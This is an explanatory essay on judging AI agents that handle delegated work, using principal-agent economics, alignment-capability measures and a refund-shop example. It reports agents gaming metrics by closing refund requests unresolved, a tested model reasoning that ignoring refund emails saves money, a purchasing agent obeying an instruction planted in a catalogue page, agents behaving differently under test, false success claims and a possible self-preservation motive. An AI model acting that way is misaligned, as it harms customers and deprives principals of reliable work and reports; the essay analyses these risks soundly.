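# Assessing whether an AI system performs its delegated task competently at acceptable cost

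## What does it mean to delegate a task well?

Delegating a task means handing it to another party to do on one's behalf. In economics and law, the principal is the party that hands over the task, and the agent is the party that does it. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The agent can now also be a software system built around a large language model (an AI model that reads and produces text). *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives the examples of a radiologist who has an AI agent write a first reading of a scan and a policyholder who has one draft an insurance claim from hospital bills and emails.

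*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for the outcome. The principal wants the work done, and for less than it is worth.

### A backlog of refund requests

Suppose a shop, the principal, tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of refund requests. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, defines a task by its objective, constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for valid completion. The shop presumably wants to refund every customer who is owed money and to refuse everyone else with a reason, but the instruction to clear the backlog includes none of this. Gabison and Xian point out that a principal can never specify a task completely, because anticipating every situation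 would take far too many resources.

The shop also has to decide the agent's scope, meaning the actions and resources the shop authorises for the task. The agent might be allowed to read orders and the returns policy, pay refunds up to a cap and write to customers, but not to change the policy or open unrelated accounts. Some of these limits are instructions and others are technical barriers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes both in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A message to the model lists the folders it may write to and explains when it must ask permission, while a sandbox (a closed-off environment) restricts the commands it runs. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

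### How an AI agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces text. The prompts, tools and control program around it, together called the scaffold or harness, turn it into an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. An attempt is one complete run of the agent on a task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers make several attempts and report a success rate, the share of attempts whose result meets the stated standard.

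Bolin describes the cycle inside an attempt, which would also work for refunds. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, a list of tools and the shop's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as looking up an order. If it returns a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Later requests may be for the returns policy, then a payment, then an email to the customer. The cycle stops when the model returns a message for the user with no tool request. That message ends the run whether or not it is true. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's final message may say that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

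Every pass through the loop costs something, and later passes involve more text than earlier ones, because each call to the model carries the history with it. Say that the first prompt is *p* tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which models process text) and that each step adds *d* more. Call number *k* then carries *p* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens, and *n* calls together carry

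*np* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long has roughly four times as much of this repeated text. Bolin acknowledges the quadratic growth and describes the remedy, prompt caching, in which the provider reuses computation from the previous call so that the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. Caching works only while the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and changing the model or tools midway loses the saving. An agent that keeps returning to one disputed order can therefore run up a large bill without issuing any refunds.

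### Four ways the job can end

In the best case, the agent pays the customers who are owed money, tells the others why they aren't, and costs the shop less than the work is worth.

The AI system may also fail visibly, for example by stopping halfway or reporting that it cannot read the order records. The shop has lost some money and time, but it knows the work isn't done and can give it to someone else.

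A third possibility is that the agent does everything right but costs too much. Every customer gets the correct answer, but the agent takes so many steps, and the staff spend so long checking them, that the shop would have done better to leave the work to a clerk. It might even have done better to pay all the small claims without investigating them.

Finally, the agent may empty the queue by closing requests it has not resolved. The queue then looks the same as in the best case, but the customers have not received their money. If complaints and repairs then cost the shop more than the open backlog did, the agent has used a self-defeating method, one that leaves the principal worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

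Ordinary business measures can hide this last outcome. SparrowDesk, which sells customer-support software, counts a conversation as resolved by its AI agent, and bills for it, if the customer leaves after the agent's final response and doesn't write again for 24 hours. That count includes customers who gave up as well as those who got what they came for.

AI agents have also behaved this way under test. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has them run vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which customers demand refunds and the score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a three-model contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon's figures in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5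 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* suggest one way it saved money. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, against $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. The contest shows that an ordinary instruction to make money can lead to this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in business, where a real shop would face angry customers and perhaps a regulator.

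### The costs and who bears them

Four kinds of cost follow from these outcomes, and they do not all land on the party that chose the agent.

| Cost | In the refund case | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Model usage, tools, computing and time for one attempt | The shop, unless the seller charges only for resolved requests and absorbs the rest |
| Checking cost | Staff time to read exchanges and compare payments with orders | The shop |
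| Rework cost | Reopening closed requests and correcting payments | The shop, and customers who have to write again |
| Harm cost | Customers left without money the shop owes them, or with their personal data exposed | Customers, until a court, a regulator or a contract moves the loss |

Setting up the agent also takes effort. Xu and colleagues count describing the task, system integration and long-term maintenance. A shop can spread this effort over many attempts. Economists use a wider term, agency cost, for what a principal loses because the agent's aims or information differ from the principal's. That loss can appear in any row of the table.

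Who ultimately pays for harm an agent causes is a legal question. Gabison and Xian write that in the United States, a principal can be liable to third parties for choosing the agent without reasonable care, for failing to supervise it, or for damage the agent did while acting within its job. Other legal scholars would treat a faulty agent as a faulty product and hold the provider liable, partly because users are badly placed to find or repair its defects. Gabison and Xian want providers and users to divide the risk by contract, but think courts and legislators must first clarify the underlying rights.

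The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In an example about refunds, the CMA says someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. For a British shop, the cost of using an agent therefore includes some checking.

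### Why a success rate or a low bill cannot settle the matter

A success rate is only as good as the standard used to judge success. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the final records to show both a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Without the second condition, an agent that closed every ticket but issued no refunds would still meet the standard for the final records.

Even with a sound standard, a success rate counts all failures equally. A small refund to someone who missed the deadline costs the shop little, but refusing a customer whose goods were faulty may deny them a legal right. Failures also differ in how much work it takes to catch them. READY, a study cited by Xu and colleagues, found that agents with comparable accuracy when working alone may need different amounts of human assessment to meet the same deployment requirement. Two agents with the same success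 rate can therefore leave the shop with quite different total costs.

A low bill is no better a guide, because an agent can keep its bill down by leaving the emails unread. Dividing the running cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost per success, which combines the two figures but leaves out checking, rework and harm. Tomašev and colleagues reject any single measure for this reason. They argue that a principal has to balance speed, price, accuracy, privacy and risk according to its own circumstances, and that the balance can change during the work.

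### What makes a task easier or harder to judge

The DeepMind framework lists eleven characteristics of a task, including its complexity and how severe a failure would be. Four of the eleven are most relevant to judging the result.

Uncertainty is the degree of ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the chance of success. It is low for a request with a receipt and a clear date, and much higher when the decision depends on whether a kettle was broken on arrival. A wrong decision in the second case may be due more to poor evidence than to the agent's lack of competence.

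Delegated tasks can take anywhere from an instant to several weeks. On a short task, the principal can wait and check the result. For longer tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend also monitoring the process, including its intermediate states and the resources it consumes. This uses more resources but lets the principal step in before the whole budget is spent.

Reversibility is how fully someone can undo a task's effects. For example, an agent can revise an email only until it sends it. If a reversible step fails, the framework allows the system to pass the work to another agent automatically. If the step is irreversible and the stakes are high, the agent should stop or call a human.

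Verifiability concerns how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome. Tests can check code cheaply, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or laborious review. In the refund task, it is easy to check the ledger to see whether a payment went out, but deciding whether the customer was entitled to it means reading the case. When a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the principal keep splitting it into smaller pieces until each one is practical to check.

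These properties interact. A payment to the wrong account is easy to verify but hard to reverse, so an easy check helps only if it happens before the money is sent. Splitting the work also adds to what the framework calls delegation overhead, which covers negotiating, drawing up terms, verifying and deciding whom to use. For a short, predictable task of little consequence, that overhead can exceed the value of the task. When mistakes would be grave, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues base this argument on the economics of organisations. They define the properties in words but give no scale for them, so a principal still has to estimate where its own task falls.

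### The test of a good delegation

A principal has delegated well if it is better off than it would have been under its best alternative. The alternatives could include employing a clerk, using a different agent, applying a simple rule, or leaving the requests where they are. The net value of each option is the value of its result minus the running, checking, rework and harm costs that fall on the principal.

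An AI system can finish a task without improving the outcome. Xu and colleagues cite a natural experiment on the petition site Change.org, where the language of petitions changed after AI writing assistance became available, but outcomes across the platform did not improve. They conclude that we can tell what delegation contributed only by comparing it with other ways of doing the same work.

However, the principal's own costs and savings cannot be the whole test. If customers give up quietly, the shop saves money on each unpaid refund, so an agent that closed requests unresolved would pass. The comparison therefore has to be made within limits. The shop sets some of these through the agent's scope, such as a cap on payments or a rule that a person must confirm any irreversible step. Others come from outside the shop. Under UK law, for example, customers with faulty goods have statutory rights,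 which the shop must honour even when ignoring the email would cost less.

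## What do principal-agent models say about a good agent?

A shop usually sees only the results of its agent's work, such as an empty queue or a list of payments. To judge the work directly, it would have to watch every step and know as much about each refund as the agent does. Economists study this situation with principal-agent models, which describe what a principal should offer an agent, and how much to spend on monitoring, when the two have different aims or information. They developed these models with company managers, insured drivers and farm workers in mind, so some of the theory may not carry over to software.

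### The three parts of agency cost

If principal and agent both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide the resulting agency cost into three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss.

Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's conduct. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The refund shop monitors its agent when a manager reads a sample of the agent's emails, and also when the shop caps payments. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal. The company that supplies the refund agent might, for example, promise to reimburse wrong payments and buy insurance to back the promise. Residual loss is the money value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions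 differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Reducing one part of the agency cost often increases another. A manager who read every email would leave very little residual loss, but her salary might exceed the cost of all the mistakes she caught. A sensible principal therefore accepts some mistakes, and an agent's perfect record may be a sign that the principal is spending too much on supervision.

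Residual loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a perfectly loyal agent would have done. *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure* (Ang, Cole and Lin, 2000) uses small American companies run by their sole owner as a baseline. Such a manager pays for any waste himself, so in theory there is no agency cost between owner and manager. The paper compares these companies with other small companies on operating expenses relative to sales and on sales relative to assets. It finds higher agency costs where an outsider ran the company, and lower ones where the manager owned a larger share. The evidence is indirect, since companies that hire outside managers may differ in other ways too. A shop could do something similar by having the owner handle one batch of refunds and comparing the results with the agent's.

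### Hidden action

To put numbers on these losses, economists usually start with the hidden-action model, in which the principal sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. In the version used by Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, events run in this order:

1. The principal offers a contract that fixes the agent's pay for each possible result.
2. The agent accepts if it expects to do at least as well as it would elsewhere.
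3. The agent chooses how much effort to make, out of the principal's sight.
4. Effort and luck together produce a result, and the principal pays what the contract promises for it.

The agent must find the contract worth accepting (the participation constraint), and the pay must make the effort the principal wants the agent's best choice (the incentive constraint). A principal that could see effort would need only the participation constraint, because it could pay for effort directly.

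One of Holmstrom's examples is a machine repairman. The harder he works, the longer the machine runs on average, but even a well-kept machine may fail early. The owner sees only how long it ran. A fixed wage would protect the repairman from bad luck but give him no reason to work. Pay that rises with running time gives him a reason, but it also makes him bear a risk he dislikes, and the owner has to compensate him for that. With the numbers in the example, the best compromise gets half the effort the owner would get by watching him.

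### The cheapest way to induce each action

To find the best contract, most early analyses replaced the incentive constraint with a simpler condition, that a small change in effort would not benefit the agent. The economist James Mirrlees showed that this is generally invalid, because a small change may not benefit the agent even when a large one, such as giving up altogether, would.

*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) splits the principal's problem into two stages. The first stage finds, for each possible action, the cheapest set of payments that would make the agent choose it. If the agent's satisfaction from pay is separate from its dislike of the work, this is a convex programming problem, which means that any solution better than those near it is also the best overall. In the second stage, the principal chooses the action with the largest *B*(*a*)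 − *C*(*a*), where *B*(*a*) is the expected benefit of action *a* and *C*(*a*) is the lowest expected pay that induces it.

Suppose an agent can choose high or low effort. High effort succeeds 80% of the time and costs the agent 20. Low effort succeeds 40% of the time and costs nothing. Success is worth 80 to the principal. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average income minus the cost of effort. It has no outside income, and the principal cannot fine it.

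In the first stage, low effort needs no pay at all, so *C*(low) = 0. To get high effort, the principal offers a bonus *w* for success. The agent is willing to work hard if

0.8*w* − 20 ≥ 0.4*w*, which means *w* ≥ 50.

At exactly 50 the agent is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it then does what the principal prefers. The smallest sufficient bonus is therefore 50. The principal pays it 80% of the time, so *C*(high) = 40. The second stage compares what is left for the principal.

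| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 32 | 64 |
| Least expected pay when effort is hidden | 0 | 40 |
| Left for the principal | 32 | 24 |
| Least expected pay when effort is visible | 0 | 20 |
| Left for the principal | 32 | 44 |

The principal settles for low effort and keeps 32. If it could see effort, it would pay 20 for high effort and keep 44. The difference of 12 is what Jensen and Meckling call a residual loss.

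The first stage minimises the principal's cost of inducing an action, which in this example is twice the agent's own cost of effort. An agent offered a bonus of 50 could slack off and still collect it 40% of the time, for an average of 20, so the principal has to pay enough to leave the agent at least 20 after its cost of effort. The principal's cost also differs from efficiency as the economist Michael Farrell used the term, which compares the inputs a producer uses with the output it gets from them.

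High effort adds 0.4 to the chance of success at a cost of 20, so it is worthwhile overall when success is worth more than 50. But getting that effort costs the principal 40, so the principal pays for it only when success is worth at least 100. Between those two values, an able agent does mediocre work under the best contract the principal can write. A low success rate can therefore be due to the terms of the job rather than the agent's ability.

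The result depends heavily on the rule against fines. If the principal could pay 30 for success and charge 20 for failure, the gap between the two would still be 50 and the agent would still work hard. Its average pay would drop to 20, and the principal would keep the full 44. The problem can disappear when the agent is risk-neutral and payments have no limit, which is why Holmstrom assumes an agent who dislikes risk. An AI agent has no money to pay a fine, but the company that sells it could pay one.

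### Which information belongs in the contract

The principal may have more to go on than the final result. It may have a supervisor's report, a log or a customer's complaint. Holmstrom calls such a signal valuable if a contract that uses it can make both sides better off. He proves that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative, which means that it adds something about the agent's action to what the result already reveals. In symbols, let *x* be the result, *y* the signal and *a* the action. The signal is uninformative when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together can be written as

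*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*).

The action appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about the action from *y*.

The repairman's machine might also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. The repairman then bears less risk for failures he couldn't prevent, so the owner pays less for the same effort. The same reasoning suggests that a shop should record whether a refund went wrong because the order database was down.

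In the earlier example, even a noisy signal of effort can save the principal money. Suppose a log looks good 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort, whether or not the task succeeds. The principal pays a bonus only if the task succeeds and the log looks good. That happens 72% of the time with high effort and 12% with low effort, so the smallest sufficient bonus is 20 ÷ 0.60, or about 33. Expected pay falls from 40 to 24, the principal keeps 40, and high effort becomes the better choice. If the log looked good half the time regardless of effort, the bonus would have to rise to 100 and expected pay would stay at 40.

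Holmstrom's result shows when a free signal has some value, but not how much. No signal can be worth more than what the principal would gain from seeing the action itself. In the example, that gain is 12 (44 minus 32), and the noisy log is worth at most 8. A principal can spend less on signals by investigating only after a bad result, or at random, and Holmstrom shows that both still yield useful information. Deciding how much checking to buy at a given price requires a separate calculation.

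The log in this example is useful only while it reflects the agent's effort. If the agent writes the log and can make it look good without doing the work, the log is no more useful than the coin toss. The same is true of an AI agent's closing message that every refund has gone out, if the agent would send that message whether or not it had issued the refunds.

### When part of the job goes unmeasured

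Some parts of most jobs are easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests, and preferred a fixed salary.

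A simple version of the model shows why the opponents could be right. An agent spends *t*₁ hours on a part of the job that the principal can measure and *t*₂ hours on a part that the principal can't. Its pay is *αt*₁ plus a fixed sum, and how much it dislikes the work depends only on the total hours, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Moving an hour from the unmeasured part to the measured part earns the agent *α* and makes the work no more unpleasant, so if *α* is positive, however small, the agent will spend all its time on the measured part. If *α* is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either part and will split its time as the principal asks, as long as it is willing to do some work for a fixed wage. So a fixed wage can be best even when the principal can measure one part well and the agent responds strongly to incentives.

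The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the rewards should be for any other activity that competes with it for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why ordinary employment contracts include so few incentive payments. The same reasoning applies to companies that sell AI agents. A company that bills the way SparrowDesk does will earn as much when a customer gives up as when the customer gets a refund.

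Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests two things a principal can do besides changing the pay. One is to restrict what the agent may do, and they find that such constraints take the place of rewards when performance is hard to assess. A salesperson on commission can safely have some freedom to run personal errands, because the commission gives her a reason to return to selling, but a clerk on a fixed wage needs tighter rules. The other is to divide the work so that one agent gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. In the refund shop, one agent could issue payments that a person has already approved, while another investigates disputed cases with no target for how many it closes.

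### Does an AI agent fit the model?

An AI agent earns no wage and does not dislike effort. If the agent's cost of effort in the worked example were zero, the principal could get high effort without a bonus. Careful work would still use more computing, but the principal would pay for that directly, so the conflict of interest behind the hidden-action model would disappear.

Gabison and Xian have further doubts about the analogy. An agency relationship requires both parties' consent, and they argue that language-model agents cannot yet give real consent. To change such an agent's incentives, a principal would also have to understand what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds to the same incentives as a person.

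Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, accept that an AI agent has no interests of its own. They argue that agency costs remain because instructions are never complete, the agent acts on information that the principal never sees, and the principal sees the results but not the steps that led to them, unless it keeps a detailed record.

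The main example is an imagined purchasing agent that may reorder factory supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. It reads a seller's catalogue page with an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. Neither the agent nor its principal had any interest in overpaying. The agent overpaid because of what it had read, and the losses grew because nobody was checking its purchases.

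The theory of incomplete contracts deals with the first of these problems. It began with cases where nobody can write a full contract, such as hiring a researcher to invent something that neither side can describe in advance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) applied the theory to AI systems and pointed out that law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. For example, a clerk told to clear a backlog of emails knows not to simply delete them. Gabison and Xian draw on this work to note that a human agent may recognise that a task involves information too sensitive to pass on, while an AI agent may need clear instructions.

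The size of the gap for current systems is an empirical question. Language models learn many human customs from the writing they are trained on. But a decent clerk would not have reasoned about refund emails the way Claude Opus 5 did in the vending-machine test.

The original principal-agent model still applies to the people and companies behind the software. When a customer pays by the token, for instance, a provider may gain by secretly using a cheaper AI model than the customer expects. This is ordinary hidden action. Because the provider has money to lose, its contract can include bonuses and penalties, even if the software would not respond to either.

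### What the principal can choose instead of pay

If incentive pay does nothing for the software itself, only monitoring and bonding remain. Darapaneni and colleagues reinterpret bonding as limits built into the agent, and they let the principal adjust the agent's scope. A wider scope means less supervision but a larger residual loss when something goes wrong. They sketch this trade-off as a formula for how many actions to leave unreviewed, but nobody has estimated its parameters.

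They also consider chains in which one agent delegates to another. If each step loses a share *ε* of what the principal intended, then *k* steps lose

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*.

If each step loses 3%, five steps lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. These figures are also illustrative and assume that no later agent corrects an earlier one's mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent in the chain should get wider authority than the one before it, and that at least one should check against an independent source.

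Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, stays closer to the employment model. Before each task, the principal chooses the size of the AI model, how long it may think, how much memory it gets, its level of authority and how thoroughly to verify its work. Authority runs from reading files, at level 0, to spending money or deleting things, at level 4, where a person must approve each action. The principal looks for the combination that gives the largest value of

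*vp* − *C* − *r*.

Here *v* is the value of success and *p* is the probability of success. *C* is the cost of computing, delay and verification, and *r* is the expected damage from incidents, which grows with the square of the authority level.

Su also keeps hidden effort in the model and has the principal pay bonuses in computing credits. The smallest bonus that produces high effort is *c*/(*s*Δ), where *c* is the cost of effort, Δ is how much effort adds to the chance of success, and *s* is the probability that the principal checks a claim and corrects it if it is false. With the numbers from the worked example and perfect checking (*s* = 1), the bonus is again 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. If *s* falls to 0.5, the bonus doubles to 100. That is more than the 80 that success is worth, and Su assumes no principal would offer it. Weak checking can therefore prevent a principal from getting good work from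 an agent capable of it.

The model also covers repeated dealings, in which an agent may work hard now to keep future bonuses. Suppose the bonus in the example is only 40 and the principal withdraws it for good after a failure. Slacking now brings the agent 16 and working hard brings it 12. Under Su's formula, the agent will work hard if a gain in the next round counts for at least a quarter as much as the same gain today. But Su derives the formula by assuming that slacking always ends the arrangement and hard work always preserves it. In the example, a hard-working agent still fails one time in five and a slacker succeeds two times in five. With those odds, the next round has to count for at least half as much as the present one. Su also warns that an agent with something to lose from being shut down may learn to protect its own position.

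The largest gains Su reports come from a simulation of 3,000 tasks, repeated 20 times. Compared with a fixed model and fixed instructions, the full scheme raised the value delivered per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67 and reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33.3% to 11.5%. These figures come only from simulation, where the agent is a set of equations that specify how it responds to bonuses, checks and continued employment. Even so, raising the bonus by half had no detectable effect on value per unit of cost. Cutting authority to level 1 reduced it by about three-quarters, because the agent could no longer do many of the tasks.

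Su then ran a smaller test with two real language models on 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Su ran each task under four conditions, for 240 runs in all, and a program checked every answer. In some runs the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. This made no detectable difference with the small model, which succeeded 87% of the time with the message and 90% without it. The result fits the view that promised wages are not an incentive for a system that cannot spend them, although 60 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

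Changing the resources raised the success rate to 100%. Su sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget, and gave every task external verification and one retry after a failure. All of the improvement came from the 15 scheduling tasks, of which the small model had completed only 9. Su made the changes together, so it is unclear which of them was responsible. The cost rose by a factor of 4.8, assuming the larger model costs four times as much per token, and the value delivered per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. Su calculated that the extra spending would have improved that ratio only if the small model had succeeded less than about 21% of the time.

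## Did the agent fail from inability or from different aims?

An agent that does a task badly may be unable to do better, or it may be aiming at something other than what its principal wants. The remedy depends on the cause. In Su's test, a promised bonus made no detectable difference but extra resources did, which suggests that the small model lacked the ability. If the model had been able to do the tasks but was working towards something else, the extra resources might not have helped.

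### Trying to help and managing to help

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition is about motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano would therefore call an assistant aligned even if the assistant buys the boss apples, thinking the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. Knowing more about the boss would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

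If a shop's refund agent refuses a valid claim because it misread the returns policy, it has failed from inability, and a clearer policy or a better model may fix the problem. An agent that refuses the claim because refunds reduce the shop's balance has different aims from the shop, and a better model might find more ways to refuse. The shop would have to narrow that agent's scope, watch it more closely or get its developer to train it differently.

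Christiano concedes that his definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system aims at whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and yet people don't generally aim to maximise it. He adds that it may be meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned if it is too limited even to recognise its operator.

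### Putting numbers on alignment and capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses payoffs instead of motives. In a delegation game, each principal leaves all decisions to one agent, and every outcome has a payoff for the principal and another for the agent.

An agent's capability is the share of its own attainable payoff that it secures, given what the other agents do:

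capability = (payoff obtained − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available).

The formula does not depend on why an agent falls short, so a careless agent and a slow one can get the same score.

Alignment measures how similar the agent's payoffs are to the principal's. The raw numbers can mislead, because payoffs of 10, 4 and 0 express the same preferences as payoffs of 25, 13 and 5. Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise each set by subtracting a constant, such as the mean, and dividing by the size of what is left. If *P* stands for the principal's normalised payoffs and *A* for the agent's, then

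alignment = 1 − ½ ‖*P* − *A*‖.

The double bars stand for a distance. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Alignment is 1 when the two parties have identical preferences and 0 when their preferences are exactly opposed.

By this measure, the assistant who buys apples may count as misaligned. If the formula uses the payoffs the assistant acts on, apples have a higher payoff than oranges for the assistant but not for the boss. Christiano would call the same error a lack of knowledge.

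### Two agents with the same result

Suppose investigating a disputed refund is worth 10 to the shop, sending a voucher is worth 4, and ignoring the dispute is worth 0. Agent X has the same payoffs as the shop, so its alignment is 1. It sends a voucher, so its capability is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Agent Y also sends a voucher, but its own payoffs are 2 for investigating, 10 for the voucher and 0 for ignoring the dispute. Perhaps its training rewarded closing cases quickly. Y gets the highest payoff available to it, so its capability is 1.

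To find Y's alignment, subtract the mean from each set of payoffs. The shop's become 5.33, −0.67 and −4.67, and Y's become −2, 6 and −4. Dividing each set by its length (7.12 for the shop and 7.48 for Y) gives

*P* = (0.75, −0.09, −0.66) and *A* = (−0.27, 0.80, −0.53).

The distance between them is 1.36, so Y's alignment is 1 − 1.36/2 = 0.32. Two uncorrelated sets of payoffs score about 0.29 under this version of the measure, so Y's preferences are almost unrelated to the shop's.

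Both agents deliver 4, and the shop can't tell from the voucher which agent sent it. It can find out by changing the options. Suppose X sends vouchers because it doesn't know how to investigate, and it would rather send a voucher than do nothing.

| What the shop does | Value delivered by X | Value delivered by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the options as they are | 4 | 4 |
| Teaches the agent how to investigate | 10 | 4 |
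| Stops it from sending vouchers | 0 | 10 |

Teaching helps X but makes no difference to Y, which could already investigate. Without vouchers, X has nothing useful left to do, while Y investigates because it prefers 2 to 0. The test depends on a guess about why X falls short. If X picked at random, it would investigate half the time once the vouchers were gone, and the shop would need several attempts to distinguish it from Y. An agent that recognised the test could also behave differently during it.

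The example also shows that improving an agent can hurt its principal. An agent with Y's payoffs that investigates by mistake has a capability of only 0.2, but it delivers the full 10. If the shop trained it until it stopped making mistakes, it would send vouchers and the shop would lose 6.

### How much the principal can lose

Sourbut and colleagues prove that alignment and capability are orthogonal, meaning that they can occur in any combination. Alignment depends on the payoffs and capability on how the agent plays, so an agent can score high on one and low on the other. In real AI systems, though, the two may well be related, since the same training affects both.

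They also prove an upper limit on what principals lose compared with their best outcome. For one principal and one agent it reduces to

loss ≤ *r* · (*u*\* − *u*) + 4*KM* · (1 − alignment).

Here *u*\* is the agent's payoff from the option that is best for the principal, and *u* is its payoff from the option it chose. *M* is the length of the principal's centred payoffs, 7.12 in the example, and *r* is *M* divided by the length of the agent's centred payoffs. *K* is a constant that depends on how distance is measured, and with three options it can be as low as 0.82. The shop loses 6 in both cases, but the limit is 6 for X and about 8.2 for Y. The limit is less precise when alignment is low because the formula allows for the worst way the payoffs could differ.

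With several agents, principals can lose even if each agent is faultless. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its road gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both take the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. Whatever one car does, the other does better on the motorway, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games such losses can be almost as large as the entire range of possible payoffs. Their full bound therefore includes a measure of how well the agents cooperate.

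In simulations of randomly generated games, principals did better as each measure rose. Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from a limited sample of outcomes, using 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 possible outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer judging capability has to compare what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and may never see the better outcomes if the agent's ability is fixed.

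That finding may not carry over to AI agents, because the simulated observer could see both the agent's and the principal's payoffs, and nobody can directly observe a language model's payoffs. Researchers have had to infer the aims of real agents, human or artificial, from what those agents do when their circumstances change.

### Overpaying in Italian public offices

Public bodies often pay different prices for the same goods. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) distinguishes two reasons. Active waste benefits the official who makes the decision, for example through a bribe. Passive waste benefits no official and can come from red tape.

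To separate active from passive waste, they used a change in the officials' options. In 2000 Italy set up Consip, a central agency that negotiates prices at which public bodies can order directly. Prat, Bandiera and Valletti explain the reasoning in the 2008 working paper, *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*. If the bodies that pay the most are also more likely to switch to Consip, their overpayment is probably passive waste. A poor negotiator should welcome a ready-made deal, while an official who takes bribes from a supplier has a reason to stay away. Giving officials the option of Consip resembles teaching the refund agent how to investigate, which changes X's behaviour but not Y's.

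The data covered 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods and services, such as paper, desks and laptops, by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. Central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods. Bandiera and colleagues attributed 83% of the estimated waste to passive causes.

However, the officials were not entirely free to choose. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) points out that central government was required to use Consip for longer than other bodies were. That may partly explain why it bought more from Consip, although officials could opt out by declaring that Consip's products didn't meet their needs. Passive waste also includes more than inability. A skilled buyer burdened by red tape would overpay too, and training would not help.

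Lotti and colleagues found further evidence that many buyers lacked knowledge. After Consip entered the market for a product, prices also fell by 22% for bodies that kept buying on their own. The less competent buyers made most of these savings, mainly on complicated goods such as laptops and projectors. Prices did not seem to depend on whether a Consip deal was available at the time, so the buyers had probably learned what the goods should cost instead of using the deal as a bargaining threat. A published price may also make corruption harder, because an inflated bill is easier to notice.

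### Estate agents selling their own homes

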